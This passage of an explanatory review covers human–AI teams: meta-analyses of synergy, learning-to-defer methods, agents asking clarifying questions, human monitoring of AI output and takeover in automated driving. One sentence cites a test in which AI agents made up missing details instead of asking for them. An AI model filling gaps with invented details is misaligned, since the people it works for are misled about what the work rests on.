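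Most of the 2024 evidence also seems to be about AI helping people. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is usual with an AI adviser but not with deferral.

The inclusion rules of AutoAnalysis also favour experiments in which AI helps people. A paper must report how people performed alone, but need not report how the AI performed alone. An experiment that tests whether a doctor improves an AI's results does not qualify if it compares the team only with the AI. Both database searches used words such as "assist", "aid" and "help", but none for deferral, monitoring or oversight. Following citations may have recovered some of the studies the searches missed.

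The 2024 analysis compares the team with the AI alone, which is the relevant comparison when a person helps an AI. The average was 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so adding a person may have brought no gain. But most of those people were receiving advice, so the figure is a poor estimate of what they could do if they handled only the AI's hard cases. Someone could sort the existing experiments by who helped whom, but there may be too few cases of people helping AI for a reliable comparison.

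### Did people have a chance to learn?

A person can overrule an AI selectively only if they have some idea of when it is wrong. Most experiments give people no way to find out, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). Participants typically work through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learn the right answers. Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what teams could achieve.

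They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and coded whether participants received *outcome feedback*, meaning they were told the correct answer after deciding. Only ten included conditions with feedback. The table gives average synergy as g, with the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference | Bayes factor |
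|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) | 2.36 |
| Those where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) | 21 |

The Bayes factor in the last column compares the hypothesis that synergy differs with feedback to the hypothesis that it doesn't. A value of 1 favours neither, and a value of 21 means the data are 21 times as likely if there is a difference. Across all studies the evidence is slight, with an 84% probability that synergy is higher with feedback. Among studies with explanations the evidence is strong, with a probability of 97%. Among studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence of a difference (Bayes factor 0.59).

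The evidence is stronger that teams do badly with explanations but no feedback (Bayes factor 17) than that they reach synergy with both (Bayes factor 4, with a range that includes zero). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations direct people's attention to useful features, but people need feedback to check whether the AI uses those features well. This is plausible, but none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the ten that offered it may have had higher synergy for other reasons, such as the task or the relative strength of the AI.

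Experiments that do vary feedback give the idea only partial support. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date. Participants made their own predictions, then revised them after seeing an AI's. They were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and to receive no explanation, a general explanation or one for the particular case. Feedback reduced errors in the first of two experiments but had no clear effect in the second. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment, whether or not participants also received feedback.

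Feedback also made people's use of advice more extreme. The share of revisions that went further than the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People often went against the AI after following it had led to a poor result. Ahn and colleagues scored only ten cases per person and analysed errors rather than synergy, so a longer experiment might still find the combined benefit that Berger and colleagues expect.

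Feedback helps people tell a good adviser from a bad one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions with a language model. With feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

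Synergy usually requires people to distinguish the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A doctor who learns that an AI is right on 80% of scans still doesn't know which 20% it gets wrong. But when Berger and colleagues reanalysed three datasets case by case, they found that people do learn during an experiment, and the results look less pessimistic once the analysis allows for this. How much this learning matters in practice depends on the job. A forecaster soon sees whether a prediction came true, while a radiologist may never find out what a patient's scan really showed.

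### How far the averages can be trusted

AutoAnalysis bases its synergy figure on only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI alone. Those who do may study unusual tasks or systems. Leaving out eight experiments with outlying results shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

Results also vary widely. In AutoAnalysis, about 94% of the variation in synergy reflects differences between the studies rather than sampling error. In the 2024 data, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall. A hospital therefore cannot predict from the average alone how its own team will do.

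Looking at a single field makes the comparisons more alike but leaves very few of them. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models, but could combine only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without it, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost useless.

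The reported gains over people alone are probably too high. In both meta-analyses, small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. A standard method for estimating the number of missing studies found none in AutoAnalysis, but that does not rule out publication bias. The synergy results showed no clear sign of this bias.

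AutoAnalysis also excludes preprints, so its evidence lags behind current AI. The models used for the review are almost certainly newer than those in most of the experiments it covers. If the 2024 pattern holds, stronger models will help people more but make synergy harder to achieve.

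## How does a human make up for an AI's weaknesses?

In Zahedi and Kambhampati's survey, people help AI by solving cases, fixing failures and teaching. These three forms of help place different demands on people's time, availability and quality of work.

| What the person does | Time | Availability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves cases | New work for every case the AI passes on | Someone must be free when the case arrives | A wrong answer spoils one case, and second opinions cost extra |
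| Finds and fixes failures | Long sessions of demonstrating or reviewing | The work can often wait for a convenient time | A disagreement may be the person's mistake |
| Teaches | Repeated advice while the AI learns | The teacher must be there at the right moment | The AI may carry bad advice into later cases |

### When to hand over a case

A system that defers has a *classifier*, which predicts the answer, and a router, which researchers also call a *rejector*. For each case, the system goes through four steps:

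1. It estimates the chance that its own answer is right.
2. It estimates the chance that the person's answer would be right.
3. It subtracts the cost of asking from the person's chance.
4. It hands over the case if the result is higher than its own chance.

The penalty for asking a doctor a question has to be on the same scale as errors. A penalty of 0.05 means that 20 questions count as much as one wrong diagnosis.

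Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the average loss of such a system as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

- x is what the AI sees, y is the true answer and m is the person's answer.
- h(x) is the classifier's answer.
- r(x) is the rejector's decision, with 0 for keeping the case and 1 for handing it over.
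- ℓ is the cost of using the classifier's answer, and ℓ_exp is the cost of using the person's, including the cost of asking.
- 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise.
- E is the average over all cases.

Suppose every error adds a loss of 1 and asking the person adds a loss of c. If the AI keeps a case, the expected loss is 1 minus the AI's chance of being right, and if it hands the case over, the expected loss is 1 minus the person's chance of being right, plus c. Choosing the smaller loss gives the rule in step 4.

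Here are three X-rays with a cost of 0.05:

| X-ray | AI's chance | Doctor's chance | Doctor's chance minus cost | Who answers | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92% | 87% | AI | 0.05 |
| B | 60% | 85% | 80% | Doctor | 0.20 |
| C | 55% | 58% | 53% | AI | 0.45 |

The average loss is 0.23, compared with 0.30 if the AI answers all three and 0.27 if the doctor does. The AI has the lowest confidence on X-ray C but keeps it because the doctor would hardly do better. A simpler system that sent the AI's lowest-confidence cases to the doctor first would send C before B.

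The loss L is hard to minimize directly, because it jumps whenever a decision flips. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Let p_y(x) be the probability the model gives to the true answer and p_⊥(x) the probability it gives to deferring. The training loss for one case is

−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥(x).

The first term rewards the model for finding the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on past cases that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a flexible enough model learns the best rule by minimizing this loss when there is no penalty for asking the person.

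Pure deferral wastes whatever the AI knows about the cases a person answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which the AI sees one clue, the person sees another, and neither clue alone is enough to identify the right category. Combining the clues works better than even an ideal rule that picks the right answer whenever either member has it. This fits the chest X-ray results, where accuracy rose most when the router could send a radiologist the AI's suggestion along with the image.

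An AI can instead ask for the person's answer and combine it with its own evidence. The *value of information* is how much that answer would improve the decision on average. If no possible reply would change the decision, asking has no value, however unsure the AI is. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, calculate this value from three estimates: how likely each answer is to be true, what the person will probably say, and how likely each answer would be given the person's reply. The AI asks the person when the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking.

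The calculation gets harder when one reply is weak evidence. Suppose five volunteers call a galaxy spiral and two call it elliptical. One more vote can't change the majority, so it seems to have no value, but four more votes could change it. Zahedi and Kambhampati describe a method that accounts for this by simulating whole sequences of future answers.

### Training the AI and the rule together

The simplest way to build a deferral system is to train the most accurate AI possible and then add a rule for when to hand a case to a person. But the AI may then use much of its limited capacity on cases that the person will handle anyway. Wilder and colleagues trained the AI and the rule together, and describe their methods as the first to do so. Mozannar and Sontag developed their own method at about the same time.

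Mozannar and Sontag use two groups of cases to explain the advantage of training the AI together with the rule that decides which cases go to the person. The person is always right on the larger group, and the AI can only separate categories with a straight line. If the AI trains alone, it fits one line to both groups, which probably works for neither. If it trains together with the rule, it can fit its line to the smaller group and leave the rest to the person.

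Wilder and colleagues do this by blending the AI's answer with the person's during training. When the AI is more likely to query the person about a case, the person's recorded answer counts for more and the AI's own mistake adds less to the loss. Training therefore concentrates on the cases the AI will handle alone.

The tests used galaxy images and 127 slides of lymph nodes that might contain cancer. In the version based on value of information, joint training reduced the total loss, which combines errors and a penalty for asking a person. On galaxies, the reduction averaged 39% with the simplest network and about 9% with larger ones. On the slides, it was 4.5% with the simplest network and under 2% with larger ones. Larger networks gain less because a more capable model has less need to trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others.

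Joint training changed which slides the AI got wrong. More than 68% of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. The separately trained AI got 29% of that group wrong, while the jointly trained one got none wrong. But the jointly trained AI made more mistakes on slides where the pathologists were almost always right. The group had only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the exact figures could easily change with more data. The advantage of joint training grew when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm.

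Joint training does not guarantee a good team. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) show that earlier methods can miss an error-free combination of a classifier and a rejector, the rule that decides when to defer to the human, even when both are simple linear rules. They also prove that finding a nearly error-free linear pair is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

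An AI trained to cover one doctor's weak spots may also be a poor partner for another doctor. On one category, Wilder and colleagues' jointly trained galaxy model did worse than the ordinary one when it worked alone, but better when it could get a person's answer.

### Learning what a person is good at

A router needs records of a doctor's past answers, which are expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer of them. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, have the system choose which cases a person should label. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method that consults at most one of several experts on each training case and is about as accurate as methods that consult them all.

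In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) use a few of an expert's past answers to predict how that expert would do on thousands of other cases. They then use these predictions to train a system that decides when the AI should pass a case to the expert. With about 50 real answers per expert, the system came close to one trained on every expert's full set of answers. It also worked for experts who were not part of its training. On a standard set of photographs, with 100 answers per expert, the AI and experts together reached 89% accuracy, compared with 76% for the AI alone and about 82% for the experts alone.

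All the experts were simulated, and each was always right on certain categories and always wrong on the others. Real people are less consistent, and Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers can badly affect their method. They also deliberately used a weak AI so that deferring to the experts could improve on its results. When the simulated experts knew only two of the ten categories, the team's accuracy fell 3.6 percentage points below the AI's. Methods that didn't adapt to the individual expert lost about 12 points.

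A person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper introduces a rejector that learns how a person's accuracy tends to change over a session and tracks whether their recent answers were right. It scored 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than a system that ignores time on photographs labelled by simulated people, whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. With the annotators' actual recorded answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

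Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern. Without any feedback on the person's recent answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the pattern, for example during an unexpected slump. But the system can measure how well a person is doing only on the cases it hands over. If it stops sending scans to a tired doctor, it can't detect that the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use these records to monitor workers.

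The experts available to help an AI can also change over time, as can their skill. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps learning as both change. In its hardest setting, an expert can drift between perfect accuracy and guessing.

### What it is like to receive the AI's cases

Most tests of deferral use simulated people, or answers that people gave without knowing that an AI would pass them cases. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 196 people each labelled 20 distorted images. One group knew that an AI had passed them the images. A second group got images from the same pool but didn't know about the AI. A third group got a random selection of all the images.

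| | Told about the AI | Not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The AI and the people who knew about it together got 80.0% of the images right, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The published accuracies imply that the AI handed over only about one image in six. It would have been right on just 60% of those images.

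People did better because the AI passed them the images it predicted they would label better than it would, not because their labelling skills improved. The two groups given these images did equally well, so knowing about the AI made no detectable difference. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to people's greater confidence in their own ability. This is plausible, but people reported both after finishing the task, so doing well could have raised both.

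The result may not apply to a system that passes on whatever the AI finds hardest. Many of those cases may also be hard for people, and someone who sees only hard cases could become less confident. The experiment took about ten minutes and used everyday objects, so it is weak evidence about a radiologist who spends months on an AI's difficult scans. Hemmer and colleagues expect that letting people decide what to delegate would work less well, because an earlier experiment by Fügener and colleagues found that people misjudge their abilities relative to an AI's.

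### Finding failures the AI can't see

Deferral works only if the AI can predict where it will fail. A *blind spot* is a kind of error that the AI makes repeatedly without detecting it, often because its training left out something that matters in the real world. For example, a driving system trained in a simulator without ambulances might treat a real ambulance as an ordinary van and keep going, with high confidence in that action.

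Zahedi and Kambhampati describe a method that finds an AI's blind spots by comparing it with a person. The person demonstrates the task, and the system looks for features that influence the person's actions but not its own. It also records where the two would act differently and uses these mismatches to train a separate model that predicts blind spots. A mismatch doesn't always indicate a blind spot, since a driver may have pulled over to answer the phone, or both actions may have been equally good.

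People can also help decide what to fix. In another approach in the survey, workers judge the output of a system with several components. They then correct one component's output by hand, run the rest of the system on the corrected version and judge the result again. For example, if an image-captioning system misidentifies objects, workers can correct the list of objects and see whether the captions improve. Engineers learn how much a repair would help before they build it, but workers have to judge the output again after each correction.

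Disagreements between people and an AI can also reveal weaknesses on both sides. Researchers grouped cases where people disagreed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They then tested whether combining the human judgments with the tool's predictions would reduce errors.

### Teaching with a limited amount of advice

A person can also teach an AI while it learns by trial and error, usually by suggesting what to do next. Since a teacher's time is limited, it matters when the advice comes. Zahedi and Kambhampati mention four strategies:

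- **Early advising:** the teacher gives all the advice at the start.
- **Importance advising:** the teacher saves it for situations where the choice matters most.
- **Mistake correction:** the teacher speaks up only when the AI is about to make a mistake.
- **Predictive advising:** the teacher tries to foresee when the AI will go wrong.

A budget that counts only pieces of advice hides much of the cost. To correct a mistake at the right moment, the teacher has to watch the AI all the time, even if they speak only ten times in an hour. (Continuous monitoring has difficulties of its own.)

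If an AI learner asks for attention when it needs it, the teacher only has to decide what advice to give. This sped up learning in the work the survey covers. But an AI that is confidently wrong has no signal that it needs help, so blind spots remain a problem.

### Asking in the middle of a task

A person may be able to help a stuck AI by giving it one piece of information, without taking over the whole task. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's can contact remote staff when something is unclear, like how to get past a blocked road. A remote worker looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, while the car keeps doing the driving. Unlike an X-ray waiting for a doctor, a car in traffic needs something safe to do until the answer arrives. The company also needs enough staff for sudden peaks, since many cars could need help at once if a power cut turns off traffic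 lights.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software, often ask too little when an instruction leaves something out. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations got longer. In another test it cites, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about the right things by giving four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Each agent lacked several facts that a simulated person knew. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, a 10:00 deadline for one vehicle changed the best routes, but a 10:40 deadline for another did not.

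To calculate what each missing fact was worth, the researchers considered two cases, one where the fact was true and one where it wasn't. They looked for the plan that would do best in its worse case and measured how much that plan could still lose. If one plan is best either way, the fact isn't worth asking about, even if it affects profits. In a candy-making task, for example, a higher price for glucose syrup lowered the profit but didn't change the best recipe.

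The table gives each model's average loss, where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 is a plan that nobody could carry out.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan, after asking | First plan, when told everything | Final plan, after up to two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
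| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The models could usually solve the problem once they had the facts, but they were bad at finding out which facts they needed. The three that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of similar but irrelevant ones. On the larger tasks, this small difference disappeared. The test may be harder than ordinary work, because the simulated person refused to answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a colleague might well answer.

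Agents that use websites on someone's behalf have similar trouble. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks from simulated users, who often left out requirements. Across the 3,330 runs of the main experiment, the agents asked 609 questions, only 24% of which were about something the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on these users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Mistakes with stated requirements were a bigger problem than missing information. In 60% of the cases where an agent did worse than it had with the original instructions, it had tried to meet the requirements the user stated but got at least one wrong.

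Training can improve both the timing and the content of questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a written instruction to clarify either asked every time or asked vague questions. They trained a model with one reward for asking when a request was ambiguous and another for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. This model outperformed a larger one trained with a rival method. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), also trained to clarify, asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. Its decision to ask or not was correct for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear combined.

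Good answers from users can greatly improve an AI agent's work. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), coding agents with incomplete instructions did up to 74% better when they could interact with the user. But more questions don't always help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised the success rate on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, while allowing still more brought no further gain or made the results worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports the same pattern for software tasks and notes that more questions also place a greater burden on users.

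Many of these tests rely on simulated users, who may be more helpful than real ones. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people answer an agent's questions in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left it out 7% of the time. Still, the share of plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 33% on the first attempt to 8% on the last.

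## Can a person monitor an AI, and what must the AI know about that person?

People can catch many of an AI's mistakes when they have a quick way to check its work, but they are bad at watching for rare errors. A monitor, unlike a doctor who receives a deferred X-ray, has to notice the error unprompted, understand what is wrong and act in time. A monitor who succeeds at each step 80% of the time prevents only about half the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

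### Why watching is hard

Attention fades during a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A person monitoring an AI that seldom fails has a similarly dull task, with fewer failures to spot as the AI improves.

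People who monitor automation can also lose the skill to take over from it. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to step in when the automation fails. Failures tend to be the hardest situations, and someone who rarely runs the process by hand gets little practice for them. A related worry in medicine is that trainees may never learn to form their own diagnoses if they treat a language model as an answer machine. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* makes clear that much of this concern comes from viewpoint papers and surveys, which are weak evidence that anyone has lost skill.

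A person who isn't doing the task also loses track of the situation. Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness ATSA builds on, calls this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. The person has to regain situation awareness before they can correct anything. Gao and colleagues cite this problem as a reason why an AI should be able to detect the state of the person monitoring it.

Even an attentive monitor may trust the machine too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes *errors of commission*, where people follow wrong advice, from *errors of omission*, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A radiologist makes the first kind of error by agreeing with an AI that flags a nonexistent blood clot, and the second by missing a real clot because the AI didn't flag it. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises,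 traces over-reliance to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds.

### How often professionals miss an AI's errors

One of the closest tests of monitoring comes from Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI's draft reply. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four of the drafts contained errors and that the doctors could edit every draft before sending it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error properly. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so in many other cases a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

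The study was small and involved no real patients, but the frequency of errors probably made them easier to find than usual. More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, while a person monitoring a good AI may wait days for a mistake.

Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

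| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The paper describes this as automation bias, but the comparison group was getting correct answers from the AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated these two effects.

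*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same limitation but suggests how much experience helps. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
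|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The doctors' task in both diagnostic experiments was also easier than real monitoring, because they had to give their own judgment on every case and never had to stay alert through hours of correct output.

### What helps people catch errors

Reviewers do better when they can compare the AI's output with something they already know. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports, for example, that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who has just talked to the patient can often see that a note contains the wrong drug. Missing information is harder to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Checking also takes time. Clinicians in one simulation needed an average of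 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

People do less checking or correcting when it is laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

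Another approach is to have people commit to their own answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer about whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold only 67 times. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 cases, about 7% of all assessments, and a wrong answer for the AI's right one in the other 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it did make the estimates less accurate.

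The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is less reassuring than it looks next to the mammogram results. The switches also did more harm than good, so algorithmic correction failed. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output can make people stick with wrong answers, which may be why the clinical studies that HIFA summarised favoured showing the output from the start.

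People may try harder when the task matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine recruited online workers with little stake in the outcome. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 61% lower odds of following an AI's wrong identification than the general public. But the doctors who reviewed patient messages were also experts doing familiar work, and they missed most of the errors.

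In live use, doctors may rely on AI less than these experiments suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI's draft replies and edited nearly all the ones they used. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' referrals. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. Neither result shows that doctors would notice a serious error.

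A more direct test gave doctors cues about which recommendations might be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors with AI training to assess six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

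The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic lights. If the lights made the difference, they did so by making part of the monitor's job closer to deferral, since a red light marks the cases for the doctor to examine. But an error that all the models share could still get a green light, and the doctor might then be even less likely to question it.

### A driver, a film and a hazard

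Gao and colleagues illustrate ATSA with an invented example of a car that drives while its owner watches a film.

1. **Normal driving.** The car controls itself, an arrangement they call function delegation. Driver and car agree about who does what, but the car does not detect that the film is occupying the driver's eyes and ears. It therefore has no reason to expect that a warning might go unnoticed.
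2. **Hazard.** The car detects danger ahead. The driver's attention is still on the film.
3. **Warning.** The car flashes and beeps to pass on what it has detected. The driver may miss the signal, because people often fail to notice even obvious things when they are concentrating on something else. By the time the driver responds, the car may have already worked out what the hazard is and what will happen next. It can pass this on through a voice message or a display on the windscreen.
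4. **Takeover.** The driver takes the controls but needs time to get used to driving again.
5. **Shared control.** During this recovery period, driver and car both act on some of the controls, such as the steering wheel.
6. **Return.** Once both have confirmed that the danger has passed, the car drives alone again.

Gao and colleagues name adaptive cruise control as the system in charge, but it manages only speed and distance, so the driver has to keep watching the road. A driver can watch a film only with *conditionally automated driving*, in which the car does all the driving until it reaches its limits and then alerts the driver to take over. That driver isn't monitoring the car and has a few seconds to respond to the alert. If the car doesn't detect a hazard, the driver gets no warning and isn't watching the road to notice it.

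### How long drivers need

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures *takeover time* from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, which the review cites, found an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers also take much longer than the average. Four car manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers with an average of only 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over directly to the road.

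In one of the reviewed experiments, Körber and colleagues used a sound to give younger and older drivers seven seconds' notice to take over at 120 km/h. A car travels about 230 metres in that time. Some of the drivers were talking on the phone. The table shows their average takeover times in seconds.

| Traffic | Younger, no task | Younger, on phone | Older, no task | Older, on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
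| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Heavy traffic slowed drivers by 0.9 to 1.0 seconds compared with light traffic, while the phone conversation never added more than 0.4 seconds. So a car that monitors only the driver would miss much of what determines takeover time.

In another experiment in the review, by Yoon and colleagues, drivers watching a video also reacted quickly, taking over in 1.88 to 2.42 seconds on average in light traffic. They took over about 0.3 seconds faster when the warning combined at least two of light, sound and vibration than when it used only one.

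A driver can turn the wheel quickly without understanding the situation. Researchers often give drivers seven seconds' notice to take over, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still had low situation awareness with that much notice. Drivers given five seconds acted after 2.10 seconds, compared with 2.89 for those given seven, but shorter notice generally leads to worse takeovers.

More notice helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the notice to the driver and the situation:

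time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In the studies used to estimate the buffer, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to act, and the recommended notice left another 6.00 seconds. Most of the time budget is therefore for understanding the situation and completing the manoeuvre. To set that budget in advance, the car has to predict how long the particular driver will need.

### What a car can tell about its driver

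Predicting takeover time requires human interpretability, which depends on signals that each reveal only part of the driver's state.

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head position | Whether the driver is looking at the road or a phone | Whether they take in what they see |
| Eyelids | Whether their eyes are closed, and for how long | Whether they are alert when their eyes are open |
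| Steering wheel and pedals | Whether they are physically ready to act | Whether they know what to do |
| Response to a warning | Whether they noticed it | Whether they would have noticed the hazard alone |
| Heart rate and other bodily signals | Possible changes in mental load or arousal | What caused the change |

A simple monitoring system locates the eyes with a camera, works out which part of the car they are pointing at and runs a timer. The rating organisation Euro NCAP sets such time limits in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). Closing the eyes for one to two seconds counts as a microsleep, and closing them for at least three seconds counts as sleep. A driver counts as unresponsive if their eyes stay closed for six seconds or if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. Glances away that add up to ten seconds within half a minute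 count as distraction even if each one is short.

Liang and colleagues consider steering and pedal sensors widely validated for predicting takeover time. In the text, they call camera-based signals of visual attention ready for use, but in a table they label them "emerging". Poor light or a covered face can interfere with a camera, and movement can interfere with a wearable heart-rate sensor.

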